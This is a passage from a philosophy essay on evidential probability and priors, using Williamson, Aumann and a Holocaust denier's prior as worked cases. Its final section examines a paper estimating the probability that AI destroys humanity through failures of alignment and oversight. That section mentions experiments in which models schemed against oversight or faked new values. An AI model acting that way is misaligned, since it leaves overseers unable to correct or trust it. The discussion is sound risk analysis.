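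Williamson thinks we have to accept this, and defends his view with an example about a die (pp. 235–236). Suppose a rock bears five inscriptions: "a one will not be thrown", "a two will not be thrown", and so on up to five. Someone chose them at random, so being on the rock doesn't make them more likely to be true. We then conditionalize on all the inscriptions that turn out to be true. If a one comes up, the inscriptions about two, three, four and five are true, which leaves one and six, so the probability of a six is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if a two, three, four or five comes up. If a six comes up, all five inscriptions are true, and the probability of a six is 1.

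So we know in advance that this procedure will raise the probability of a six from 1/6 to at least 1/2, with an expected value of 7/12. But nobody should conclude that a six is more likely than a one, because the rise comes from which truths got on to the rock. Williamson holds that what we will know tomorrow is also a selection of truths, and that it can be biased.

The analogy works as a reply to the demand that we lower the prior now. It works less well as an account of the later probabilities, because the creature has to rely on its evidence, whereas nobody has to rely on the rock. But the creature may still be better off with the detectors in one respect. If we use the squared penalty from the discussion of the square and a probability of 1/3 each for hot, cold and mild, the expected penalty is 2/9 for a credence of 2/3 in "hot or cold" and 1/6 for matching the later probabilities. The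 creature does better on this measure because, although the detectors make it underestimate the probability of extreme temperatures, they also let it know for certain when the temperature is mild.

### Are the axioms too cheap?

The raven and detector results both depend on the axioms of probability. This is especially clear for the ravens, because there would be no paradox if P could give different values to "all ravens are black" and its logical equivalent. So a critic can accept every calculation above and still ask why evidential support should obey these axioms.

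Mark Kaplan presses this question in "Williamson's Casual Approach to Probabilism", a chapter in *Williamson on Knowledge* (2009), edited by Patrick Greenough and Duncan Pritchard. Probabilism is the doctrine that the probability axioms govern degrees of confidence or support, and Kaplan complains that Williamson assumes it too freely. The complaint has some force, since Williamson has given up the betting arguments for the axioms.

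Kaplan's own view, in *In defense of modest probabilism* (2010), is more modest. He objects to the orthodox demand that an inquirer have a precise degree of confidence in every hypothesis that concerns her, because her evidence often does not warrant such precision. Williamson can reply that this objection does not apply to P, since P is not anyone's degree of confidence and he does not ask anyone to be precise. But if the evidence does not warrant a precise degree of confidence, we can still ask whether it provides a precise degree of support, which brings back the problem of the square.

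According to Luca Moretti's review of *Williamson on Knowledge*, Williamson comments on all the contributions and accepts none of the criticisms, though he concedes that some issues need more investigation. His basic answer to a charge of casualness is already in the book, where he says that the axioms show what kind of thing he has chosen to study (p. 212).

This seems a reasonable way to introduce a theory, but the results support only part of it. The probability of "hot or cold" falls on every regular prior. It therefore falls for every member of a committee of such priors, and a defender of imprecise priors can explain the fall as well as Williamson can. A subjective Bayesian can too, by treating the prior as the creature's credences, provided she agrees with Williamson about what the creature's evidence is. Williamson himself says that subjective and objective Bayesianism share the power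 to make fine distinctions, because it comes from the structure of the probability calculus (p. 212). So the detector result is good evidence for his view of knowledge and evidence, or at least shows that the view is coherent and interesting, but it does not support the claim that there is one correct P with exact values.

### Theories that need more than structure

Other philosophers have used a prior without saying in general what its values are. Goodman and Salow (2021) use one in *Knowledge from Probability* to explain how people can know things that their observations do not entail. Roughly, a person believes that the true answer to a question is among the most probable ones, counting just enough of them for their total probability to reach some threshold.

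In one of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. The probability of heads within six tosses is 63/64, or about 0.984, and within seven it is 127/128, or about 0.992. So an observer believes that heads will come by the seventh toss. If the first toss is tails, she drops that belief and believes only that heads will come by the eighth. Many theories of belief revision forbid this, because tails on the first toss was compatible with everything she believed. Goodman and Salow think their own verdict is exactly right.

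Their definitions also imply that whatever a person believes is at least as probable as the threshold, on any prior. But to get "seven" we need the values for the coin, which come from the fact that it is fair. Another of their examples shows why such facts matter. You pick a coin without looking from a bag containing a fair coin and a two-headed one, and it lands heads 100 times in a row. On their theory you can now know that it has two heads, which seems right. The prior was 1/2 for each coin, and the likelihood ratio is 2^100, or about 10^30. If the prior for the two-headed coin had been 1 in 10^30, the two hypotheses would now be about equally probable, and you would not know. Here you know the prior because you know what is in the bag. With a coin from a stranger, the conclusion depends on the judgement that two-headed coins are not that implausible, which most of us would make with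 confidence.

The main version of the theory also assumes that a person's evidence sorts situations into separate groups, so the detector creature does not fit it. Goodman and Salow modify their definitions in an appendix to allow for such cases.

At least one result depends on everyone having the same P. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". Something is common knowledge between Ann and Ben if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Aumann's theorem implies that if they share a prior and accessibility is an equivalence relation for each of them, it cannot be common knowledge that her probability for h is 0.01 and his is 0.1, even if they have different evidence about h.

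The proof averages the probability of h over all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. These situations divide exactly into groups within which Ann cannot tell one situation from another. Her probability for h is 0.01 in each group, so the average is 0.01. But the situations also divide exactly into Ben's groups, and his probability is 0.1 in each, so the average is also 0.1, which is a contradiction.

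On Williamson's theory, Ann and Ben share a prior, at least if their contexts do not pick out different notions of plausibility. A subjective Bayesian has no reason to expect this, so his single P has a consequence here that a collection of personal priors lacks. If Ann and Ben really do have common knowledge of figures that differ, and their evidence sorts situations into groups as the theorem requires, then at least one of the figures is not the probability of h on that person's evidence. The proof does not give the correct value, or show whether the mistaken figure is 0.01, 0.1 or both.

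## The Holocaust denier's starting point, and how plausibility could be known

Williamson opens his handbook chapter with people who deny the Holocaust. He writes that they lack evidence for their claim, and that it is not very probable even on the evidence they have. He thinks such observations should be commonplace.

Williamson uses the denier's case against theories on which a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, such as how things seem to her or what she feels certain of. A sufficiently consistent and blinkered denier may do very well by those standards. Suppose he is certain that every document about the death camps is a forgery. If his certainty made this part of his evidence, his denial would be highly probable on that evidence. The book has a similar example (p. 222). If evidence were whatever we are certain of, someone could manufacture evidence for her favourite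 theory by making herself certain that she had just seen her guru perform a miracle.

If evidence is knowledge, the denier's certainty that the documents are forged adds nothing to his evidence, because they are genuine and nobody can know otherwise. But his evidence includes facts that he would rather explain away. He probably knows, for example, that many survivors have described the camps and that historians accept their accounts.

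If someone knows that the Holocaust took place, that fact is part of her evidence, so it has probability 1 for her whatever the prior. The prior matters for the denier because he doesn't believe that the Holocaust took place, and so doesn't know it. Williamson makes his remark to argue about evidence, but the claim that denial is improbable on the denier's own evidence is also a claim about the prior, P.

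### What a hostile prior does to good evidence

Suppose what the denier knows is a thousand times more likely if the Holocaust took place than if it did not. The real figure would be far higher, but the arithmetic works the same way. Someone who began with even odds ends up with a probability of 0.999 that it took place. A denier who began at a million to one against ends up at a thousand to one against, a probability of about 0.001. Both applied the same rule correctly to the same evidence, and the denier's probabilities obey the axioms throughout. Evidence a thousand times stronger would only bring him to even odds, and a denier who began at a trillion to one against would still be at a million to one against.

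Even the figure of a thousand depends on the prior. Hardly any denier thinks that the testimony and the captured records came about by accident. He thinks that someone faked them. So there are two kinds of denial to consider: denial without forgery, and denial with a conspiracy that produced exactly the evidence we have. Suppose the evidence is certain if the Holocaust took place or if there was such a conspiracy, and has a probability of one in a billion otherwise. Here are a denier and an open-minded reader who has yet to look at the evidence, with invented priors:

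| Hypothesis | Reader's prior | Reader, after the evidence | Denier's prior | Denier, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust took place | 0.5 | 0.999998 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Denial without forgery | 0.499999 | 0.000000001 | 0.5 | 0.000000001 |
| Denial with forgery | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.499 | 0.998 |

The evidence rules out denial without forgery for both people and doubles the probability that each gives to forgery, but it does not change the odds between the two remaining hypotheses. A million more documents would not change those odds either, just as more green emeralds would not change the odds between "all green" and "all grue".

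The reader and the denier also disagree about how strong the evidence is. The reader thinks it is about 500,000 times more likely if the Holocaust took place than if it did not. The denier thinks it is only about twice as likely, because he believes that if there was no Holocaust, the probability of a conspiracy is about one half. He can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that he has looked at the evidence and found it weak.

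We might object that the forgery hypothesis fits so well only because it is so specific. Conspirators could have faked the records in countless other ways, and the probability of a conspiracy has to be divided among all of them. That is a good reason to give this exact version a tiny prior, as with the lottery rigged for ticket 417,223. But the denier has put nearly half of his probability on it, and no axiom forbids this.

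### How long the washing out takes

Bayesians who don't want to say that some priors are better than others can hope that evidence will remove the differences. Williamson describes a case in the book (p. 215) where this works. A bag contains ten balls, each red or black. Two people take turns to draw a ball and put it back, and each sees only her own draws. Even if their priors are quite different, they will almost certainly converge on the same opinion about the bag, provided that both started by giving some probability to each of the eleven possible numbers of black balls.

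This can take a while. Suppose the bag has six black balls, and the only alternative is that it has five. After 690 draws, of which 414 are black, the results are about 1.1 million times as likely if there are six as if there are five. Someone who began at a million to one against six is now at roughly even odds. Someone who began at a trillion to one against six still gives it a probability of about one in a million. She will change her mind if she keeps drawing, but that doesn't settle what anyone should think after 690 draws.

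The bag is also a much easier case than history. Historians have a finite number of records from the 1940s, and nobody can draw another sample. Eagle adds that the convergence theorems require people to give probability zero to the same hypotheses. When there are very many hypotheses, many pairs of otherwise acceptable priors fail this condition. The theorems also give no indication of how long convergence takes, so he concludes that they cannot explain why scientists agree *now* about what the evidence supports. Evidence can bring people to agree only if it favours one of their hypotheses over another, and the documents don't do that when the rival hypothesis is a perfect forgery.

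### Ramsey could not see it

So if the denier's prior is unreasonable, we must be able to tell this without waiting for more evidence. Keynes thought that people could sometimes simply perceive probability, which he took to be a logical relation, much as they can see that a conclusion follows from its premises.

Frank Ramsey replied in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that he did not perceive these relations. He suspected that other people didn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. If we could perceive such relations, the simplest cases should be the easiest, but nobody claims to be sure how probable "that is blue" is given only "this is red".

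Keynes reviewed Ramsey's papers in 1931, after Ramsey's death, and largely accepted his view. He agreed that our degrees of belief are part of our human equipment, perhaps given to us by natural selection. But he did not think Ramsey had distinguished rational degrees of belief from the rest.

Ramsey's argument from disagreement is strong against the view that we perceive exact probabilities, but weaker against the view that we can compare some of them. Keynes never claimed that every probability has a number, so he could have said that the red and blue objects are a case without one. People also agree about some comparisons. When ticket 417,223 wins the lottery, almost nobody concludes that someone rigged it for that ticket, although the result fits that hypothesis perfectly.

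However, Ramsey didn't need perception to explain such agreement. Following Hume, Eagle attributes it to instinct and training. Natural selection may have given us a tendency to learn quickly from experience. Scientists also learn from their mentors which hypotheses are viable and which tests are compelling, and they benefit from conforming with their colleagues. Eagle admits that this account explains our standards without justifying them.

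Our judgements of plausibility could still be knowledge. People also learn from others how to tell whether a melon is ripe. But they can check by cutting the melon open, and the question is whether a prior can be checked in a similar way.

### Educated common sense and its checks

Williamson appeals to our intuitions about plausibility, without claiming that we have a special faculty for perceiving it. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, Williamson (2004) argues that what philosophers call intuitions are just applications of our ordinary capacities for judgement. We call them intuitions when we have in mind a special kind of scepticism about those capacities. If he is right, "that is only your intuition" is no better as an objection to the judgement that the forgery is implausible than to any other judgement. But, as Williamson concedes, his account of why we should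 resist the scepticism doesn't explain how we know in any particular case.

In the handbook chapter, Williamson calls the ability to tell good evidence from bad "educated common sense". Someone who entirely lacked this ability would be in no position to theorize about evidence, because she would have too little to test her theories against. But educated common sense relies on quick rules of thumb, such as picturing evidence on a pair of scales, so theory has to correct it.

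The axioms of probability can correct a first impression of a conspiracy theory. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student. Most people they asked rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People can make the same mistake about a conspiracy theory. Each detail about who printed the documents and who coached the witnesses makes the story more vivid, but can't raise its probability. Someone who learns this should trust her first impression of such stories less, even though the axioms don't tell her what the right figure is.

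We can also check a prior by looking at how the person judges similar cases. A denier who thinks the records of the camps could easily be fake probably doesn't doubt the records of the Battle of Stalingrad, or those of his grandparents' wedding, though the wedding records would have been much easier to fake. His own ordinary judgements then count against his prior. This is the nearest thing we have to a direct test of a prior. It isn't a proof, because the axioms don't require him to treat the records of the camps like other records, and no formal rule can determine which records are relevantly alike. A more consistent denier could avoid special pleading by doubting all records of the past, but he would have to give up nearly everything he believes about history, including whatever he believes about the conspirators.

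It is also hard to know what we are judging. When a historian says that a forgery on this scale is implausible, she is partly relying on what she knows about forgeries. When the German magazine *Stern* published fake Hitler diaries in 1983, experts exposed them within two weeks. On Williamson's theory, that knowledge belongs to her evidence and not to P. Only the questions that remain after we take all such knowledge into account depend on P, such as how plausible it is that this one conspiracy, unlike others, left no trace. Nobody has much practice judging plausibility with all their knowledge set aside.

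But she doesn't need to find P first and then calculate. Williamson's theory requires her verdict to match P conditional on the evidence, however she reaches it. She can judge directly that denial is improbable on what the denier knows, and then work backwards to P. If the evidence fits the forgery as well as it fits the truth, and the forgery is still very improbable on that evidence, then it must have been far less plausible than the truth to begin with. This seems to be how we learn about priors, when we do. If so, our knowledge of P is usually no more exact than the verdicts we infer it from.

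The justification for rejecting the forgery hypothesis still can't come from the documents, because they make it more probable. *Scepticism, defeasible evidence and entitlement* makes this point more generally in reply to sceptics. It argues that in some cases a belief is justified by the prior probability of the proposition, which provides a warrant that doesn't rely on evidence. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls something similar "entitlement". The paper is tentative about how such a warrant fits into a theory that starts from knowledge, as Williamson's does.

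The denier may say that he is entitled to his prior. For Williamson, whether the denier is right depends on how plausible the forgery really is, not on whether we could convince him. Many people will find this frustrating, but the problem isn't limited to priors. In the 2004 paper, Williamson says that evidence in philosophy is always liable to be contested. We can know something without being able to prove it to an opponent who rejects our premises.

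### When careful people disagree

The denier's prior is easy to criticize. Now suppose that two careful people have the same evidence about some hypothesis and agree that this evidence is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. One started with a prior of 0.01 and the other with 0.1, neither of which looks absurd. The first now gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.09, and the second gives it 0.53.

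According to uniqueness, a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to each proposition, so at least one of them has the wrong attitude. Permissivists think that both may be rational. Philosophers have argued about this since Roger White defended uniqueness in a 2005 paper. He argued that if the evidence at a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, it is hard to see why weighing the evidence carefully would be a better way for her to get to the truth than taking a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random.

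Eagle, who is sympathetic to permissivism, discusses a related charge of arbitrariness. Suppose you chose your graduate school for reasons unrelated to the truth of your theories, such as wanting to live near New York. If you had studied elsewhere, you would have different standards and would think the same evidence counts against your favourite hypothesis. Can you still trust your view of the evidence?

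Eagle thinks you can. To adopt standards is to regard them as a good way of reaching true beliefs. So if you have adopted yours, you will think that people with different standards are likely to go wrong, even if they are rational, and that you were lucky in your training. Nobody can compare all the standards from a neutral standpoint. White's juror will likewise think that weighing the evidence by her own standards is much more reliable than taking a pill.

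This reply seems fair, but the denier can use it too. He also regards his standards as reliable and thinks he was lucky to escape our education. So a permissivist who wants to call the denier irrational has to say which priors are permissible, and "those that the person trusts" is not enough.

In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Christopher Meacham distinguishes degrees of permissivism. An extreme permissivist allows every prior that obeys the axioms. A moderate permissivist allows more than one but not all of them. De Canson's subjectivism, which requires only logical omniscience, is close to the extreme, and on that view a logically flawless denier is not irrational. But a moderate permissivist can allow both 0.01 and 0.1 for our careful pair and still rule out the denier's prior. So if we are sure that the denier's prior is unreasonable, we should reject extreme permissivism, but we have no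 reason yet to accept uniqueness.

Meacham reaches the same conclusion about grue emeralds, and he thinks the intuitions on the two sides are largely inconclusive. One example that favours permissivism is a newly created agent with no evidence. It is hard to believe that rationality requires her credence that there are several thousand chickens nearby to be exactly 0.1, or exactly 0.7. Meacham also mentions the rule that if you know only that something has a 50% chance of happening, your credence in it should be 0.5. This rules out extreme permissivism, since some coherent priors break the rule, but it still allows a broad range of priors about everything else. He argues that White's arguments don't exclude moderate permissivism either.

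Williamson can accept much of what makes permissivism attractive, because he separates how probable something is on a person's evidence from whether the person is reasonable. Thomas Kelly had objected to E = K with a case in which a demon makes someone seem to see blood on a knife. She believes that there is blood on the knife, but there is no knife. She may never have thought about how things *appear* to her, and so may know nothing that supports her belief. Yet she isn't like someone who believes it on a whim. Williamson replies that her evidence doesn't support her belief, but that she was unlucky, because the belief comes from the same good disposition that gives people knowledge when they see real knives.

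The careful pair may likewise both be exercising good judgement about plausibility while at least one of them has the wrong probability. We can then respect both as thinkers without accepting both figures. Eagle notes a similar possibility, that there is one ideal response to the evidence but people are rational if they come suitably close to it, given their limitations. This weakens the argument from examples like the chickens, because the feeling that no exact credence is compulsory may be about what we can reasonably demand of people. But it gives the careful pair little practical help, because they learn that at least one figure is wrong and, since both were careful, they can't tell which.

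They should also check that they have the same evidence. Williamson describes a man choosing between job applicants who pays much more attention to the CVs of candidates of his preferred race and gender. Everything he believes about the candidates may be knowledge, and his evidence may in fact favour one of those he prefers. His mistake was in how he gathered the evidence. People who share a prior can likewise end up with different probabilities because they read different books on the same subject. This may be part of the denier's problem too, if he reads only other deniers.

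The other complication is Williamson's remark that intrinsic plausibility can vary between contexts. Eagle suggests how this could happen. When someone says that "every student passed", which students she means depends on the conversation. Likewise, when people say that the evidence supports a hypothesis, which probability distribution they mean could depend on the conversation. It would normally be one that fits their background beliefs and makes most of what they say about evidence true. This could explain how two scientific communities can both be right when they seem to disagree. But if a group of deniers talk among themselves, the distribution that meets these conditions is a denier's prior, so "the evidence supports us" would be true when they say it.

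Williamson surely doesn't want this result, since he says without qualification that their claim is not very probable on their evidence. So he has to restrict how far plausibility can vary, and the speakers' own beliefs can't determine it. The subject of an inquiry or the range of hypotheses under consideration might be better candidates, but he doesn't say in the book.

### Eighty per cent probable, and probably not

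Williamson's theory gives us a reason to think there could be one correct prior probability even if careful people couldn't find out what it is. He shows with a simple model (pp. 228–230) that a proposition can be highly probable on someone's evidence even though it is highly probable, on the same evidence, that the proposition is not highly probable on that evidence.

The model is an infinite grid of equally probable points, which we can picture as paving stones in a vast square. A walker can tell where she is only to within one stone, so for all she knows, she is on her actual stone or one of the four next to it, to the north, south, east and west. Williamson bases this on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error, meaning that we know something only if it is also true in all situations relevantly close to ours.

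The walker is standing on stone S. Let p be the proposition that she is on one of the four stones next to S. This is false, because she is on S. But her evidence leaves five stones open and p is true on four of them, so p is 80% probable on her evidence.

Now suppose she were one stone further north. Her evidence would leave that stone, S and the three other stones around it. Of these five, p is true only on the stone where she would be standing, so p would be 20% probable. The same is true to the south, east and west. The table gives the probability that p would have if she were on each of the nine stones around and including S:

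| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 20% (p is true) | 40% |
| Middle | 20% (p is true) | 80% (this is S) | 20% (p is true) |
| South | 40% | 20% (p is true) | 40% |

So S is the only stone on which p is at least 80% probable. For all the walker knows, she could be on any of five stones, including S, so it is only 20% probable on her evidence that p is at least 80% probable. The expected probability of p is its average probability across the five stones, which is (80 + 4 × 20)/5, or 32%, even though p is 80% probable on the same evidence.

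We can't avoid this by asking only for propositions that are probably probable, or probably probably probable. Williamson points out that if p is true on a finite number of stones and we keep adding "it is at least 80% probable that", we eventually get a proposition true on no stone.

Williamson takes the idea further in *Very Improbable Knowing*. Suppose Ann's knowledge leaves open a hundred equally probable situations, and a proposition is true in all of them, so she knows it. But in 99 of them she would not have known it, because she could not have ruled out a further situation in which it is false. Then it is only 1% probable on her evidence that she knows the proposition, even though she does. With more situations, this probability can be as close to zero as we like.

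These models show that a probability can have a definite value that the person concerned can't know. But the walker can't tell how probable p is because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. She could still know P, which Williamson stipulates by making all the stones equally probable. So the grid defends Williamson against the argument that P can't have a correct value if nobody can find it, but it gives no reason to think that P has one. The square of unknown size is still a good reason to doubt that it does.

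If probabilities on our evidence can be hidden from us in this way, how could they guide anybody? Williamson thinks we can follow a rule if we often know enough to apply it, and he points out that rival theories have a similar problem. He finds it harder to know what he is introspecting than what is going on around him, so treating evidence as mental would not make it easier to know what our evidence is. That seems right about evidence, but someone who is unsure about a prior often has nothing further to look at, whereas a cook who is unsure whether the water is boiling can look more closely.

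How much an error in judging prior odds matters depends on the case. Suppose that people's best judgements of prior odds can be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If we judge that the forgery hypothesis started at a billion to one against, compared with the Holocaust having taken place, then the true figure is still at least ten million to one against. We can know that the denier is wrong about this without knowing the true figure. Now take a hypothesis whose odds, after we take all the evidence into account, are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. With an error of up to the same size, the true odds could be anywhere between 1 to 1,000 and 10 to 1, and the probability on our evidence anywhere from 0.1% to 91%.

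## Ways of surviving advanced AI, and the step from judgements to a number or a range

When nobody can judge precisely how likely a hypothesis is, it may help to split it into parts and judge each separately. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* for the hypothesis that AI will destroy humanity. They begin with an argument from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity.

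"Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer control their own lives. It does not cover AI systems merely taking political control. The period considered is the next few thousand years.

If humanity survives, one of the premises must fail, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody ever manages to build extremely powerful AI.
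- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- In alignment stories, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy us.
- In oversight stories, some of these systems do have such goals, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. Call them T, C, A and O. The probability of destruction is then

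P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity survives at the first heads, and four tails in a row mean destruction. They calculate the result for several imaginary people, who give each story these probabilities of success if the earlier ones have failed:

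| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The pessimist's and the strong optimist's probabilities differ by a factor of nine for each story and by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. Someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% also gets a wide range for destruction. The paper gives this range as 24% to 81%, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%, so it should be 32% to 81%.

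They argue that each story faces serious problems, so the strong optimist's figures are too high and the probability of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. The probability of destruction is then below 5% only if alignment or oversight would save us more than 75% of the time.

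The figure of 5% is less secure than the claim that the risk isn't tiny. Someone who gives every story 53% instead of 50% gets 4.9%, and nobody can judge the prospects of a worldwide ban that finely. But to get a risk below one in a thousand, they would have to give every story about 82%, or be nearly certain of one of them. So the method is good for working out what people's opinions commit them to, but not for deciding which opinion they should give up. The same was true of the probability axioms in the case of Linda the bank teller.

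### What the four figures rest on

The evidence about a technical plateau is the most direct. Researchers have found that language models improve predictably with the computing power used to train them, and larger models have developed new abilities. But critics such as Gary Marcus doubt that scaling will produce planning, and developers may run out of human data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles may matter more over decades than over millennia. That seems right, but it rests on the thought that a problem is unlikely to stay unsolved for thousands of years, not on any measurement.

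A cultural plateau has precedents. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and accidents such as Chernobyl made nuclear reactors harder to build. But cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal almost everywhere, and none of the successful precedents has lasted anywhere near a thousand years. An AI accident might lead to a ban, but small accidents are unlikely to persuade anyone and large ones are less likely to happen. The weight we should give the airship precedent depends on how similar airships are to AI in the ways that matter, and there is no formal rule for measuring that similarity.

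The evidence on alignment is mostly evidence of failure. *AI Survival Stories* mentions a DeepMind list of almost a hundred cases in which systems pursued the wrong goal. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add newer experiments in which models schemed against oversight or pretended to have accepted new values. These results show that alignment can fail, but not that its failure would destroy humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that nation-states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, and that humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

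They also break one argument for misalignment into further questions about how likely such a system is to seek power, how likely humans are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. They say it is enough for their purposes if this lowers the probability of alignment by a few percentage points. But a numerical estimate requires knowing whether it lowers it by three points or thirty, and the experiments don't settle that.

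The case against oversight is mainly that it has to keep working for a very long time, while every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a person noticing a problem or a switch working. Suppose, for illustration, that oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year. The probability that it lasts a century is then about 90%, but the probability that it lasts three thousand years is only 5%. If the yearly risk is 0.001%, the probability that it lasts three thousand years is 97%. The probability that oversight lasts therefore depends heavily on how low the yearly risk gets. Cappelen and colleagues expect that risk to fluctuate, because new abilities will sometimes arrive before we have safety measures for them. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no record to check it against, because nobody has yet had to oversee a system that could destroy humanity.

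All four figures are probabilities on present evidence, not values of the prior, P. But because the evidence is thin and the period is long, they must depend heavily on P.

Vredenburgh points out that people debating AI usually start by assuming that humanity survives and then ask what might go wrong, whereas with this method we start from destruction and ask what might save us. This change puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which is part of its purpose. But it can't change the probabilities, because the order in which the two sides argue doesn't affect how plausible a hypothesis is.

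Multiplying the stories' separate probabilities can also give the wrong answer. Suppose someone can't decide whether the strong optimist or the pessimist is right about the chances, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Each story then has a probability of (0.9 + 0.1)/2, which is 1/2, just as for the moderate optimist. But the probability of destruction is (0.0001 + 0.6561)/2, or about 33%, rather than the moderate optimist's 6.25%. This is because the failure of one story is evidence that the pessimist was right about the others too. Once the technical plateau has failed, the probability of a cultural plateau drops from 50% to 18%. The formula accounts for this by using conditional probabilities, but people who think about each story separately will probably supply the wrong ones.

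### Counting the futures

The moderate optimist's figures look like what someone with no information would choose. Cappelen and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. If we tried to justify them by the principle of indifference, we would run into the partition problem, because there are many ways to divide up the same futures:

| Division | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives or is destroyed, with equal shares | 1/2 |
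| Two premises, each as likely to be true as false | 1/4 |
| Four survival stories and destruction, with equal shares | 1/5 |
| Four barriers in sequence, each as likely to hold as to fail | 1/16 |
| Four survival stories and three kinds of destruction, with equal shares | 3/7 |

The last row uses the paper's definition, which counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction. The sequence of barriers gives the technical plateau 1/2, the cultural plateau 1/4, alignment 1/8 and oversight 1/16, so it is less even-handed than it looks.

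In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues call the four stories a useful way of dividing up the future and say that they "don't regard them as uniquely correct". They also accept a fifth story from the philosopher Leonard Dung's commentary, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and none can take over because the others would stop it. If this fifth barrier is as likely to hold as to fail, the probability of destruction falls from 1/16 to 1/32, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. An analyst with real information about the stories is better placed, because she can ask how much the fifth adds to what she has already allowed for under oversight.

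In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that even an indifferent person should give destruction a probability above 1/16, because the barriers overlap. Aligned AI would probably be one of our best tools for overseeing AI, so he divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, and oversight is less likely to succeed. Similarly, if a castaway could be rescued by either of two boat companies, and the second often hears about castaways from the first, then the second is less likely to come if the first doesn't.

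Grossi gives oversight in general a probability of 1/2 and splits this equally between the two groups of methods. Once alignment has failed, oversight therefore has a probability of 1/4, and the probability of destruction is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4, or 9.4%. This is 50% higher than 6.25%, although he puts the increase at about a third. If he also excludes the crude method of banning powerful AI, which has failed by this stage too, the probability of oversight falls to 1/6 and that of destruction rises to 10.4%.

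The calculation isn't quite right even if we accept indifference. Suppose the failure of alignment rules out only the oversight methods that rely on aligned AI. Before the failure, the other methods had a probability of 1/4 and no oversight had 1/2. Conditionalization rescales these to 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability of destruction is 8.3%. The original paper defines the figure for oversight as its probability if alignment has failed, so someone who gives it 1/2 should already have allowed for the overlap. But the example still shows that indifference about oversight in general gives a different answer from indifference about oversight after alignment has failed. Grossi notes that the principle he relies on is controversial.

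### Stories that nobody has thought of

Grossi's other argument doesn't depend on indifference. Like Weatherson, he separates risk from uncertainty, and he traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight and to Keynes. Under uncertainty, the odds may be hidden from us or undefined, like the values for the square, and Williamson would have to say that they are only hidden. Grossi makes the distinction because the product of the four figures reflects only risk. That product would be 6.25% whether we had measured the four inputs or made them up.

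We may be uncertain about which possibilities there are, so we could add a catch-all story for every way of surviving that nobody has thought of. If we give it a probability of 1/2, the probability of destruction falls to 3.1%. But if the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a probability of 1/2, it falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and so probably none for destruction either. That goes a little too far, because extra ways of surviving can only lower the figure. If the other four inputs are right, the probability of destruction is between 0 and 6.25%.

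Dung thinks we should accept that listing ways to survive gives an upper estimate of the risk. He doesn't think a catch-all solves the problem, because we can't estimate the probability of stories we haven't thought of. The more traditional method of listing ways AI might destroy us, such as misalignment or deliberate misuse, gives a lower estimate because we may overlook some of them. Using both methods gives a range. If the lower estimate is above the upper one, we have made a mistake somewhere.

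This is a useful check, but the estimates are bounds only if the individual inputs are correct. Someone who is far too confident that a ban would work can get a figure for destruction that is much too low, even if she has forgotten many other survival stories.

Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You think of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be strange if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list. But we know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Their list of ways to survive may be nearly complete, as they think, but that is another judgement about plausibility, and the final figure depends on it.

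Grossi also worries about failed attempts to put up a barrier. Suppose that an accident leads governments to ban AI research and funding dries up, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. Our methods of oversight would then be out of date, and the system might see that humans had tried to prevent its existence and treat them as a threat. The formula can account for this, because the probability of oversight given a failed ban should take failed attempts into account. But for someone deciding whether to support a ban, the more useful figure is the probability of destruction *if we try one*, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote.

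### Belief and plausibility

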